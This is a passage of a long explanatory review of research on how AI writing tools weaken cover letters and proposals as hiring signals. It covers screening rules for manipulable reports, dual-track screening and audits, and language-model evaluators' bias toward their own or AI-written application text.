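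This finding is less certain than the overall one. A second measure of accuracy differed in the same direction, but the difference between the groups wasn't clear. ChatGPT also improved average pitch quality less for writers from non-English-speaking countries, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. Still, the finding fits the earlier example of the careful non-native speaker, whom an employer can judge more accurately after a grammar check.

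### What employers now make of a tailored proposal

Galdin and Silbert studied Freelancer.com jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of getting it as much as bidding about $26 less. By spring and summer 2024, the same advantage was worth only about $15, a drop of over 40%.

Before ChatGPT, employers had good reason to value tailored proposals. Workers who spent longer on an application sent better-tailored proposals and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. After ChatGPT, time spent on the application still predicted a five-star job, but tailoring no longer did. Among proposals written with the platform's tool, those that took longer were less tailored, so an employer who sees only the text can no longer tell who made an effort.

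Cui and colleagues found a similar decline within months of the launch. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. Unlike the estimates of the tool's effect on tailoring, these figures compare all workers before and after the launch, with no comparison group of workers without access. Other changes in spring 2023, such as the spread of GPT-4, could therefore account for part of the decline.

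Workers who didn't use the tool also lost out. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Employers couldn't see which proposals were written with the tool and seem to have discounted all of them to some degree. Employers who had hired on the platform shortly before the launch cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, while less experienced employers cut it by just over a quarter.

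In a second experiment by Abbas Nejad and colleagues, 401 recruiters in the Netherlands had the same difficulty, doing no better than chance at telling which letters applicants had written with ChatGPT. When the researchers told them which letters these were, the recruiters rated the best letters written without ChatGPT more highly and were more likely to invite those applicants to the next stage. Strong writers would therefore benefit if employers could reliably tell who had written their own letters.

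These declines are proportionally large, but they start from a small base. Even before the launch, tailoring explained less than 0.03% of the variation in who got a callback on Freelancer.com. Most applications there fail regardless of quality, so no single feature could explain much, but employers were clearly never choosing people mainly by how well their proposals matched the job post.

### Reputation and its cost to newcomers

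Freelancer.com employers could also judge workers by their past jobs and reviews, which the platform displays and uses to rank applications. Cui and colleagues found that the link between this reputation score and callbacks grew 22% stronger after the launch. They found no clear change at the job-offer stage, so employers seem to have used reputation mainly to decide whom to talk to. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the value of a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation rose from about $28 to about $46.

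Suppose a worker's reputation is one standard deviation below a rival's, but their proposal is one standard deviation better tailored. Based on these values, the worker could have matched the rival's chances by bidding about $2 less before ChatGPT, but would have had to bid about $31 less in 2024. This change could make it harder for newcomers to get started, because workers can build a reputation on the platform only by getting jobs there, and a good proposal was one of the few ways to get a job without one.

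The share of applications from workers who had never won a job on the platform also rose, from 13% before ChatGPT to 21% afterward. Cui and colleagues warn that the shift may favor established workers, but they don't measure how newcomers fared. They also point out that first-time job seekers and college applicants may have no comparable record to offer. The premise that employers lack a substitute signal is much more plausible for a student applying for a first job.

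Other substitutes may weaken too. *AI and the Market for Signals* cites an experiment at a British university in which almost all AI-written exam answers went undetected and earned higher marks than real students' answers. Grades from unsupervised exams could become as easy to fake as letters. Vaccari therefore emphasizes evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as results from a supervised work trial, but employers can offer only limited opportunities to produce it.

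Platforms can also create new signals by charging for them. *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?* (LaMontagne) describes two field experiments on online labor platforms. In one, workers could bid platform coins for one of three places at the top of an employer's list. Paying for a place raised a worker's chance of getting the job by 41%, but only about a fifth of that gain came from a label telling employers that the worker had paid, and the rest came from being at the top. Employers who saw the label were more likely to hire the same worker again, which suggests that the matches were good.

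In the other experiment, workers could rent an "Available Now" badge for about 30 cents a week. An earlier free version had become almost meaningless because 89% of workers said they were available at least 30 hours a week. Workers who rented the badge already had stronger records. Employers who could see the badge signed about 2.6% more contracts.

Everyone paid the same price for the badge, so it didn't work quite as Spence described. Applicants differed instead in how much they benefited, since a message from an employer is worth more to someone who is free to take the job and likely to get it. Such signals show interest and availability better than skill, and applicants with little money may struggle to pay even a small fee for every application.

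### Did employers hire less able people?

Galdin and Silbert calculate that without written proposals, employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulation, not an observed change. Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the market from data from before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals and calculated whom employers would hire based on price, reputation and other visible facts.

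Able workers lose out in the simulation partly because they tend to have higher costs of doing the job, perhaps because they have better alternatives. Without a proposal to justify a higher price, they can't compete with cheaper workers. Reputation does little to help them, because visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in estimated ability. These estimates are based on workers' prices and the effort they put into applications, so they may miss skills that show up in a good record but not in a proposal.

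Cui and colleagues found no visible change after the launch in the share of the platform's jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project, and no change in the prices workers asked for or received.

Both papers can be right because the simulation removes all the information in proposals, whereas real proposals kept some of their value and employers gave more weight to reputation. Cui and colleagues also followed the market for only about five months after the launch, and they call their findings on its overall effects preliminary.

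Totals can also barely change while different people get the jobs. In the simulation, the share of jobs that employers fill falls only from 71% to 70%. Employers come out very slightly ahead, because paying about 5% less makes up for hiring weaker workers. A platform that tracked only how many jobs it filled could easily miss a large change in who got them. Able workers would bear most of the loss and would have no way of knowing why they were getting less work.

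The completion rate is the closest thing to a direct test of whether employers started to choose much weaker workers, since more projects should then have failed. In Galdin and Silbert's longer data, the completion rate after ChatGPT was 99% of its earlier level. This counts against a severe drop in the ability of the people hired, although AI may have helped weaker programmers finish work they would once have failed to complete. The average winning bid fell by about 5%, from $113 to $108, as the simulation would predict. But the average of all bids fell by about 4%, so workers may have lowered their prices for other reasons.

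The evidence that text has lost value as a signal is strong, at least on this platform. The evidence that employers therefore hire worse people is much weaker and depends mostly on a model. Abbas Nejad and colleagues also had to use a model to estimate the wider damage, and put the loss of efficiency at no more than 0.8%. All the data on application text end by July 2024, before the current generation of AI tools, and people rather than AI models judged the applications. Newer tools could make text even less informative, or weaken the other evidence that employers used instead.

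### When employers use AI to write job posts

Employers send signals too. A detailed job post takes time to write, so writing one suggests that the employer has thought about the job and means to fill it. Emma Wiles and John Horton studied AI help with writing job posts on an online labor platform and, according to Cui and colleagues, found that it increased the number of posts but not the number of matches between workers and employers.

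BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* describes what appears to be the same study. The posts became more generic, and job seekers could learn less from them about how serious the employer was. For each post, job seekers lost about six times as much from wasted effort as employers gained from saving time. Generic posts may also make applications less informative, because workers have little chance to show that they understand a project the post barely describes, whether they or an AI write the proposal.

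## Screening rules for applicants who use AI

Galdin and Silbert found that tailored text has lost much of its value as a signal on at least one large platform. Employers there can give the text less weight, ignore it, or ask for something else. The best option depends more on how unequally AI helps applicants than on how much it helps them.

### How unequal manipulation ability muddies a report

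A *report* is anything an applicant produces for the employer to judge, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment. *Manipulation ability* is how easily a person can produce favorable features, apart from merit. It might come from a better AI model, practice at prompting, or fewer scruples.

Suppose each report equals the applicant's quality plus s times their manipulation ability. If quality and manipulation ability are independent and both have a variance of 1, reports have a variance of 1 + s², and quality explains 1/(1 + s²) of it. Quality explains 50% of the variance when s is 1 but only 10% when s is 3, where manipulation ability explains the other 90%.

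*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that as people gain more from a high report, the report reveals more about their ability to manipulate it and less about what they would have done anyway. Showing the report to more observers can therefore make it less informative for those who already had it. For example, applicants have more reason to inflate an assessment score that 50 employers accept than one that only a single employer accepts.

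### Why the employer should underweight the report

The employer can lower s by giving the report less weight, because applicants then have less reason to inflate it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) works out what weight the employer should choose. In its model, the employer estimates quality as w times the report, and applicants inflate their reports in proportion to w. In the simplest case, s equals w, and quality and manipulation ability both average zero. The estimate then leaves out a share 1 − w of quality and includes w² times manipulation ability, so its average squared error is (1 − w)² + w⁴.

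| Weight w | Variation in reports that quality explains | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the report) | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (best) | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (stable under retraining) | 68% | 0.32 |
| 1 (expect no gaming) | 50% | 1.00 |

An employer that trains its model on reports from before anyone gamed them will choose a weight of 1 and do no better than if it had ignored the reports. If it keeps retraining, the weight moves to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and eventually settles at 0.68. This is the performatively stable weight, but a slightly lower one would do better. Because 0.68 fits the current data as well as possible, lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit, and it reduces gaming, which makes every report more informative.

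The employer then has to keep the weight at 0.59, even though the reports it receives at that weight would justify 0.74. Switching to 0.74 would cut the error to 0.26 until applicants responded, and then raise it to 0.37. A small employer has even less reason to keep the lower weight, because applicants respond to what employers in general reward. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a competitive market may therefore end up at the stable weight, and that government intervention could improve on it.

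If a new tool made everyone three times as responsive to the employer's weight, the best weight would fall to one third and the error would rise to 0.56. As the spread in manipulation ability grows without limit, the best weight approaches zero.

### Strategic feature collapse

A weighted sum is only one kind of rule, and a more elaborate one might do better. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Pengyu Qian and Sophie Yu study every possible rule, including lotteries and menus of options. In their model, an employer hires a fixed share of applicants, who differ in *observable quality*, *latent quality* and *manipulation ability*. Observable quality summarizes credentials and work history, which the employer sees. Latent quality covers useful attributes that the employer can't see. Manipulation ability has no effect on how well someone does the job.

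Applicants report their latent quality. Reporting the true value or a lower one costs nothing. An applicant with latent quality x and manipulation ability θ who reports a higher value r incurs a cost of c((r − x)/θ), where the cost function c rises at an increasing rate. With a squared cost, for example, exaggerating by 1 unit costs 1 if θ is 1 but only 0.25 if θ is 2. A job is worth 1 to every applicant, so none spends more than 1 on manipulation. Qian and Yu judge a rule by the value of the people hired minus what applicants spend on manipulation.

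An example with the squared cost shows why the spread in manipulation ability matters. Suppose latent quality ranges from 0 to 1 and everyone has a manipulation ability of 10, so each person is willing to exaggerate by up to 10. A required report of 10.5 then admits exactly those with latent quality of at least 0.5, even though AI has made exaggeration easy.

If manipulation ability is spread evenly from 1 to 11, regardless of quality, the best applicants are only 10 percentage points more likely than the worst to meet any requirement in the middle of the range. If the range is 1 to 101, the difference is 1 point.

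Qian and Yu prove that as manipulation ability varies more widely among applicants with the same credentials, the benefit of using reports disappears under every rule. The socially optimal rule approaches a simple ranking by observable quality. They call this *strategic feature collapse*. A tool that helps everyone equally doesn't cause it.

The collapse can make hiring much worse. In one of the paper's examples, half the applicants get jobs, observable and latent quality each range evenly from 0 to 1, and an applicant's value is observable quality plus four times latent quality. Choosing at random would give an average value of 2.5, choosing by credentials would give 2.75, and choosing with full knowledge of both qualities would give about 3.52. In the limit, credentials are the best available basis for choosing, even if they are a poor guide, because reports have become useless.

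An employer also can't tell from the theorem how close it is to that limit. Qian and Yu show that the benefit of reports can vanish arbitrarily slowly, depending on how manipulation ability is distributed. They also assume that nobody can manipulate observable quality. That assumption is safer for a license the employer can check than for grades from unsupervised exams.

### Dual-track screening

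While the spread is still limited, reports can help a few people with weak credentials. Under Qian and Yu's *dual-track* rule, the employer hires applicants with strong credentials directly, without a report. Some applicants below the usual cutoff can qualify with a very strong report. The employer slightly raises the cutoff for direct hiring to keep the total number of hires the same.

This works because manipulation ability has an upper limit. If it ranges from 1 to 11, the employer can require a report of 11.75. Even the most skilled manipulator will exaggerate by at most 11, so nobody with latent quality below 0.75 passes. Applicants who pass have an average latent quality of about 0.92.

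However, only 0.3% of applicants on this track pass. Even an applicant with the highest possible latent quality needs nearly the highest manipulation ability to pass, and the chance of having that much is 2.5%. Those who pass spend at least 95% of what the job is worth to them. In Qian and Yu's calculation, a hire from this track is therefore a gain only if the new hire is better than the person they displace by more than the job is worth to the new hire.

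Qian and Yu prove that, under some further conditions, no rule can do noticeably better when the spread is large. This is partly because so little is left to gain. In one of their worked examples, the benefit of using reports, as a share of the value of hiring on credentials alone, is about 0.7% divided by the spread, or roughly 0.07% for a spread of 10.

A single requirement is enough when the cost function is a simple power, such as a square. With some other cost functions, the employer does better by also giving a weaker report some chance of a job. In one example, a report about half as high earns a 16% chance.

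The rule would be hard to apply. The employer has to know how much the best-equipped applicants can change their applications, and a new AI model could alter that overnight. The track also doesn't help a talented person with an ordinary AI tool.

### Costly requirements that don't affect who gets hired

A private employer has no direct reason to consider the burden its screening places on applicants. In Qian and Yu's example, an employer chooses whom to hire by credentials alone but also requires a high report from those people. They all meet the requirement, so it doesn't affect who gets hired. If AI has raised everyone's ability to manipulate reports much more than it has widened the differences in that ability, the burden of meeting the requirement can offset almost all of the job's value to the people hired.

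The employer does equally well with or without the requirement, so the theorem shows that such waste can persist, not that employers will choose it. It also suggests that an employer that finds its cover letters or take-home tasks no longer affect its choices can drop them and save applicants the work.

Some costly requirements give employers useful information. In the field experiments that LaMontagne describes, small payments showed employers who was interested and available. Qian and Yu's model can't capture this benefit because every applicant in it values the job equally.

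### If AI helps weaker applicants more

The collapse result assumes that manipulation ability is independent of latent quality among applicants with the same credentials. Qian and Yu acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker writers and weaker applicants most, though the studies they cite don't test the independence assumption directly.

The earlier formula shows how much the correlation between quality and manipulation ability affects what an employer can learn about quality from reports. The table gives the share of the variation in quality that the employer could explain from reports at different correlations.

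| s | Correlation −0.5 | Independent | Correlation +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 0% | 20% | 57% |
| 3 | 4% | 10% | 48% |

If AI helps weaker applicants more, reports lose their value sooner. In the bottom left cell, higher reports even go with slightly lower quality. The employer can't exploit this by favoring rough letters, because anyone can write one. Qian and Yu prove that under any rule, between two people with equal observable and latent quality, the one with more manipulation ability is at least as likely to get the job. This advantage hurts the employer when weaker applicants tend to have more of that ability.

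There is an exception when applicants differ only slightly in their ability to manipulate. If AI gives weaker applicants a slightly larger boost, it narrows the gaps between reports without changing their order much. Frankel and Kartik find that the best weight can then exceed 1, because the employer has to widen those gaps again.

If manipulation ability is positively correlated with quality, reports keep some value however large s becomes, so strategic feature collapse needn't happen. But an employer that relies on this correlation is partly selecting people for their tools, and will misjudge able people who lack them. The correlation may also differ between groups of applicants, as it seemed to between countries in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*.

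### Rewriting every résumé again

An employer can try to make applicants' tools more equal instead of adapting to the differences between them. In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) propose a method that doesn't require knowing who used AI. The employer runs every résumé through its own language model, scores both the original and the model's version, and keeps the higher score.

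Suppose two equally qualified applicants have résumés that would fail as originally written. One applicant's AI tool has a 60% chance of lifting the résumé over the cutoff, and the other's has a 20% chance. If the employer also rewrites each résumé with its own model, which independently has a 50% chance of lifting it over the cutoff, the applicants' chances of acceptance rise to 80% and 60%. The gap between them falls from 40 percentage points to 20, and it keeps shrinking as the employer adds more rewrites.

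Cohen and colleagues tested this on 520 real résumés, half from designers and half from project managers. Applicants counted as qualified if their occupation matched the job. The employer and a randomly chosen half of the applicants could use GPT-4o, while the other applicants had a weaker model or none. The table shows the results when the other applicants had no model.

| Job | Qualified people accepted, before and after | Size of the gap between groups, before and after |
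|---|---|---|
| Project manager | 11%, 14% | 10 points, 5 points |
| Designer | 22%, 38% | 27 points, 1 point |

The gains were smaller when the other half had GPT-3.5. When they had GPT-4o mini, which was free at the time, there was little gap to remove. Even with the extra rewrite, the system turned away most qualified people.

The scheme's guarantees assume that the employer's cutoff is one no unqualified person can pass, and that it stays the same after the change. Without such a cutoff, the extra rewrite would give unqualified people a second chance too. Cohen and colleagues also assume that language models change a résumé's style but not its facts. An applicant whose chatbot reminds them of forgotten work on a charity newsletter would keep that advantage, because the employer's model can only improve the wording of the résumé it receives. The test used one open-source scorer that compares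 words with the job description. A language model that scores résumés may give higher scores to certain models' text, which would need a separate correction.

### Adding a cheap test before the interview

Employers can also collect better evidence. Qian and Yu describe *Can labor markets function in the age of AI?* (Ashlagi, Johari and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a firm that finds it expensive to evaluate applicants fully. As AI makes application materials less informative, the firm relies more on experience and may reject inexperienced people who would have done well. A cheaper assessment between the application and the full evaluation can give them another chance.

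In an example with invented numbers, 8% of inexperienced applicants would be good hires, each worth $5,000 to the firm, and a $500 interview reliably identifies them. Interviewing an applicant at random brings in only $400 on average, less than the interview costs. Applicants with strong cover letters used to have a 20% chance of being good, which made them worth interviewing, but a strong letter no longer identifies such applicants. Suppose the firm adds a $20 test that 80% of the good applicants and 20% of the others pass. About 26% of those who pass are good, so interviewing one of them brings in $1,290 on average. That is well above the combined cost of the $500 interview and the roughly $80 spent on tests for each person who passes.

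If AI lets 80% of the others pass too, the share of good applicants among those who pass falls back to 8%. The test therefore has to be hard to do with AI, which probably means supervising applicants while they take it. Qian and Yu point out that Ashlagi and colleagues' model takes the quality of application materials as given, so it leaves out how applicants change their materials in response to the firm's rule.

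*Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) does include such responses. In its model, researchers choose between studying their field deeply and using AI to write many papers without understanding it. Recruiters see the number of papers and the result of an interview, which everyone with real understanding passes and some of the others fail. Suppose the job is worth 10 and deep study takes a strong researcher 4 more in effort than the shortcut, measured in the same units. The shortcut is then the better choice unless the interview catches at least 40% of the people who don't understand their field.

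Even an accurate interview may not get researchers to study deeply. If recruiters won't hire for papers alone and believe that nobody studies deeply, they treat every pass as luck and hire nobody. Researchers then have no reason to study, which confirms the recruiters' belief. If recruiters value papers enough to hire for them alone, the interview no longer affects hiring and everyone takes the shortcut. Pal and Park find five stable patterns in all, and several can occur under the same conditions. A department that introduces a better interview may therefore also need to convince students that the result will count.

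### Checking claims and penalizing false ones

Underweighting a feature that people can fake also hurts those who report it honestly. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) let the decision-maker keep using such features by checking them and penalizing fakes. In their example, a rejected loan applicant needs one more point to pass. Earning a credential would reduce the applicant's payoff by 0.6, and overstating assets would reduce it by 0.2. The payoff is 1 for getting the loan and −1 for getting caught, a difference of 2.

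If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the applicant's expected loss from overstating assets is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, and the applicant cheats. At 40% detection, the expected loss rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead. The switch happens at 20%, so the same person may game the same scoring rule or improve, depending on how often the lender detects fakes.

Checking more than 20% of the time wouldn't deter this applicant any further, but it would falsely accuse more honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that welfare is highest when the checks are just strong enough to stop gaming. A 40% chance of losing 1 deters as well as a 4% chance of losing 10. They also find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks with severe penalties, whereas someone who counts that harm prefers more checks and milder penalties.

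The easier AI makes faking, the more checking is required. If applicants could fake the asset figure without effort or expense, the lender would have to catch 30% of fakes. Audits also work only on claims that can be verified. An employer can verify a degree or a former job title, but a letter that AI has made more persuasive may contain no false statement. Audits will deter applicants as the model predicts only if applicants know roughly how likely a check is.

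### When today's rule changes tomorrow's gaming

Using a screening rule can make it easier to game the following year, even if it works at first. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of US colleges that made admissions tests optional during the pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, while spending moved to essay coaching and extracurricular activities. An employer that starts relying on take-home coding tasks could similarly create a market for tools that complete them.

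Their method chooses a rule for each of two periods. In the first, the decision-maker knows what it costs people to change each feature. For the second, it knows only a range of possible costs, which depends on the weights it chooses now. It picks the first-period rule that gives the best total result over both periods if the second-period costs are the worst in that range, taking into account that it can adjust the rule once it sees them. For example, it might accept an error of 13% instead of 10% in the first period to avoid one of 30% in the second.

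In simulations partly based on US admissions data, the method was less accurate in the first period but had lower total losses over both periods. Part of the gain came from changing people's costs in ways that discouraged gaming. But Alhanouti and colleagues assume that the decision-maker can predict the range of future costs, which few employers could do for the next generation of AI tools. An employer with a small share of the market would also have little influence on which tools people build.

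### Tasks on which expertise still matters

In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) argue that screening can still work if employers set the right tasks. They distinguish *creative effort*, such as working out how to approach a new problem, from *mechanistic effort*, such as writing standard code. Experts achieve more with the same creative effort, but mechanistic effort works equally well for everyone, and AI makes it more productive.

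Suppose an hour of creative effort earns an expert 10 points on a task and a novice 4, while an hour of mechanistic effort earns either of them 3. Reaching 40 points takes the expert 4 hours and the novice 10, so a high score is a good signal of expertise. If AI raises the return on mechanistic effort to 12 points an hour, both switch to it and finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes. An evaluator can then no longer tell from the score who is the expert.

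Competition makes the problem worse because less able contestants put extra mechanistic effort into raising their scores. Qiu and colleagues find that concentrating rewards on top performers encourages more creative effort. They recommend tasks that depend mainly on judgment and on diagnosing unfamiliar problems.

The evidence comes from nearly 1,500 programs that people submitted to machine learning competitions on Kaggle. A language model counted the creative and mechanistic techniques in each one. Stronger contestants scored about 4% higher than weaker ones and used roughly one and a half to two times as many creative techniques, but about the same number of mechanistic ones.

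All of these competitions took place before ChatGPT, so they show only that scores could separate contestants when AI was weak. The model also assumes that AI raises only mechanistic productivity, which now looks doubtful. Pal and Park note that AI can make progress on long-standing mathematical problems, and that its users can produce impressive research without understanding it. If AI can supply creativity too, making a take-home task more creative won't restore the signal.

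Some employers are changing what they test for. According to Qiu and colleagues, Google is piloting interviews in which candidates fix broken code with an AI assistant, and interviewers judge how well they direct it and check its output. Skill with AI is then part of what the employer wants to measure, not noise. Frankel and Kartik advise giving less weight to data that applicants can manipulate, but that advice can reverse in such cases because their result depends on the employer caring mainly about what people would do without gaming.

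## AI on both sides in hiring and medical claims

In most of the studies described so far, people judged the applications. An employer that screens with a language model faces a further problem, because the model may respond to a text's style as well as its facts, and a similar model may have written the text. *Self-preference* is a language model's tendency to rate its own text above equivalent text from another source. When self-preference is strong, an applicant's score depends partly on which AI tool they used.

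### How often a model picks its own résumé summary

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested nine models on 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before AI writing tools became common. Each résumé included a summary of the person's strengths, typically about 50 words long. Each model read the rest of the résumé and wrote its own summary of 30 to 80 words. The same model then saw only the two summaries, in random order, and had to pick the stronger candidate.

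The measure of bias is the probability that a model picks the summary it wrote minus the probability that it picks the other one. The model has to pick one, so a model that picks its own summary half the time has a bias of 0, and one that always picks it has a bias of 100%.

Eight of the nine models had a positive bias, ranging from 26% to 98%. Some of that could be because the models wrote better summaries. Xu and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate the bias for summaries of equal quality, adjusting for features such as length, vocabulary, tone and overlap with the rest of the résumé. The regression gives each model a number β, and the bias is e^β/(1 + e^β) − 1/(1 + e^β). For GPT-4o, β is about 2.3, so the bias is 91% − 9% = 82%.

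After this adjustment, the larger models had biases of 67% to 82%, meaning they picked their own summaries about 83% to 91% of the time. Small models were much less biased. Mistral-7B had a bias of 28%, a 3-billion-parameter version of LLaMA had about 12%, and a 1-billion-parameter version had none.

### Better content or a familiar style

The adjustment may not capture everything that makes a summary better. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the job seeker's own summary mentions a friendly attitude and a talent for solving network problems. GPT-4o's version, which draws on the whole résumé, adds a degree, a second language and experience as a teacher and nursing aide. An evaluator that sees only the summaries gets more information from GPT-4o's, so choosing it could be reasonable.

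Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B consistently picked their own summaries, even in pairs where people thought the human-written one was better. This is evidence of bias, although only three people judged each type of comparison.

In another check, the models polished the job seekers' summaries under instructions not to add or remove information. Applied to the resulting estimates, the same formula gives a bias of 49% for GPT-4o (down from 82%), 64% for DeepSeek-V3 (down from 72%), and 69% for LLaMA-3.3-70B (down from 79%). Extra content therefore probably explains much of GPT-4o's original result, but all three models still favored the polished wording by a wide margin.

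### Own text or any AI text

An applicant who wanted to exploit self-preference would need to know whether a model favors only its own text or AI text in general. If it favors only its own, the applicant would have to guess which model the employer uses. Otherwise, any good AI tool would work.

When Xu and colleagues had models choose between their own summaries and another model's, most of the bias disappeared. After the adjustment for quality, DeepSeek-V3 had a bias of 15.5% against LLaMA-3.3-70B's summaries and 12% against GPT-4o's. LLaMA-3.3-70B showed little preference, and GPT-4o leaned toward DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

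Evidence from outside hiring also suggests a general preference for AI-written text. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two products, two academic papers or two films. Both options were the same item, described once by a person and once by a model. The table shows how often models and people chose the option that GPT-4 had described.

| Item | Models | People |
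|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Academic papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

People preferred the AI-written descriptions less strongly than the models did, especially for products, so better writing alone probably doesn't explain the models' choices. But the human sample was only 13 research assistants, and the gap disappeared for film descriptions written by GPT-3.5.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the same data to separate models' preference for their own text from their preference for AI text in general. Each of the five models had judged text from all five, including itself. After adjusting for how popular each writer was and how much each evaluator liked AI text, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than other models' text. The plausible range is −0.8 to 4.6 points, so there may be no effect. An effect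 of 5 points would very probably have shown up in the data. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses its business interest in the answer, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the public data.

Xu and colleagues suspect that models favor their own text because they can recognize it. In a simpler explanation, which Żatuchin cites from Wataoka and colleagues, models give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A model's own text would then score well because it is familiar, and so would text from similar models. This fits the hiring results better than the idea that models reward text for being their own. If models favor similar styles, an applicant whose style scores badly with one model may also do badly with others, particularly since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors tend to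 coincide.

### From pairs of summaries to a shortlist

To estimate how this bias could affect applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each run they entered five candidates twice, once with the original summary and once with a summary written by the evaluator. The evaluator then chose four of the ten entries for interviews. An unbiased evaluator would choose two of each type on average.

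Entries with a summary written by the evaluating model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in agriculture and the automotive trade. These figures are averages across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, and no real employers or applicants took part.

The effect on each person also depends on how many others use AI. Suppose 100 equally able people apply for 20 interviews, 78 of them use AI, and the screening model makes AI users 60% more likely than the others to get an interview. Each AI user then has a 21.8% chance and everyone else has a 13.6% chance. Without the bias, everyone would have a 20% chance, so AI users gain less than 2 percentage points while the others lose more than 6. Once most people use AI, the bias mainly penalizes those who don't, so some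 may feel forced to use a tool they would rather avoid.

### Two ways to reduce the bias

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, they instructed the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé and to focus on the quality of the content. In the second, they took a majority vote among the original evaluator and two small models that showed little self-preference.

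| Evaluator | Original bias | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it worked well for only one of the three models. The vote worked better for all three, but possibly just because it added randomness. If the two small models chose at random, they would outvote the large one a quarter of the time, which alone would halve the bias, from 82% to 41% for GPT-4o. Random votes would also override the large model when it had correctly picked the stronger candidate. Xu and colleagues compared the remedies only on bias, so an employer should check that a panel still picks good candidates before relying on it.

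### When every applicant uses AI

Xu and colleagues mostly compared AI text with human text. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when every applicant uses AI but they use different models. They matched each of ten job descriptions, from primary school teacher to chief financial officer, with 50 real CVs. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, for a total of 5,500 letters.

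Nine of the eleven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, ran on company servers. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, were small enough to run on a laptop. The nine hosted models also scored candidates from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone, and both together. They repeated each evaluation four times, for a total of 414,000 evaluations.

For each candidate, Pagan and colleagues compared an evaluator's score for one letter with that evaluator's average for all eleven. When evaluators saw only the letter, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.45 points above average, followed by GPT-4o-mini's at 0.44 and Gemini 3 Flash's at 0.36. Letters by the small local models scored poorly with every evaluator, and Llama-3.1-8B's scored lowest, at 0.53 points below average. The gap between the best and worst writers was almost a full point, compared with a gap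 of 2.25 points between the stronger and weaker halves of the candidates when evaluators saw only CVs.

These gaps shrank once evaluators also saw the CV. The largest average advantage fell from 0.45 points to 0.12, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash shared first place. GPT-4o-mini dropped from 0.44 above average to 0.05 below. The small local models stayed at the bottom. Evaluators agreed much less about which writer was best, but as strongly as before about which candidates were best.

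Some evaluators still favored their own letters, though evaluators as a group shared part of that preference. With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average, but the group also scored those letters 0.10 points above average. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored its own letters 0.14 points above average, only slightly more than the group's 0.12. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no self-preference.

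### How many strong candidates lose their place

Pagan and colleagues tested whether such small gaps could change who gets an interview. They split each job's 50 candidates into a top 25 and a bottom 25 by the evaluator's scores for their CVs, gave everyone in the top half a letter from one writer and everyone in the bottom half a letter from another, and checked who was in the top 25 afterward.

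About two of the top 25 candidates lost their places even when everyone used the same writer, because adding any letter shifts the scores a little. In the worst pairing, where the strong candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, about 1.8 more lost their places on average across the nine evaluators. With certain pairings, as many as 3.2 lost their places under two of the evaluators.

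The 1.8 figure is a worst case in one respect, because strong and weak candidates in a real pool would use a mixture of tools. But it leaves out people who write their own letters, whom Pagan and colleagues expect to lose more than anyone in the test. "Strong" means only that the evaluator gave the CV a high score. No employer had judged these candidates, and none had applied for the jobs.

Pagan and colleagues say the result disadvantages poorer applicants because they can use only models that run on their own computers, but this seems doubtful because companies also offer free hosted chatbots. GPT-4o-mini, which was free when Cohen and colleagues tested their rewriting scheme, was one of the most successful models when evaluators saw only the letter. The people most at risk may instead be those who run a local model to keep their data private. The test also can't separate the effect of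 running a model locally from the effect of its small size.

### What the evaluators rewarded

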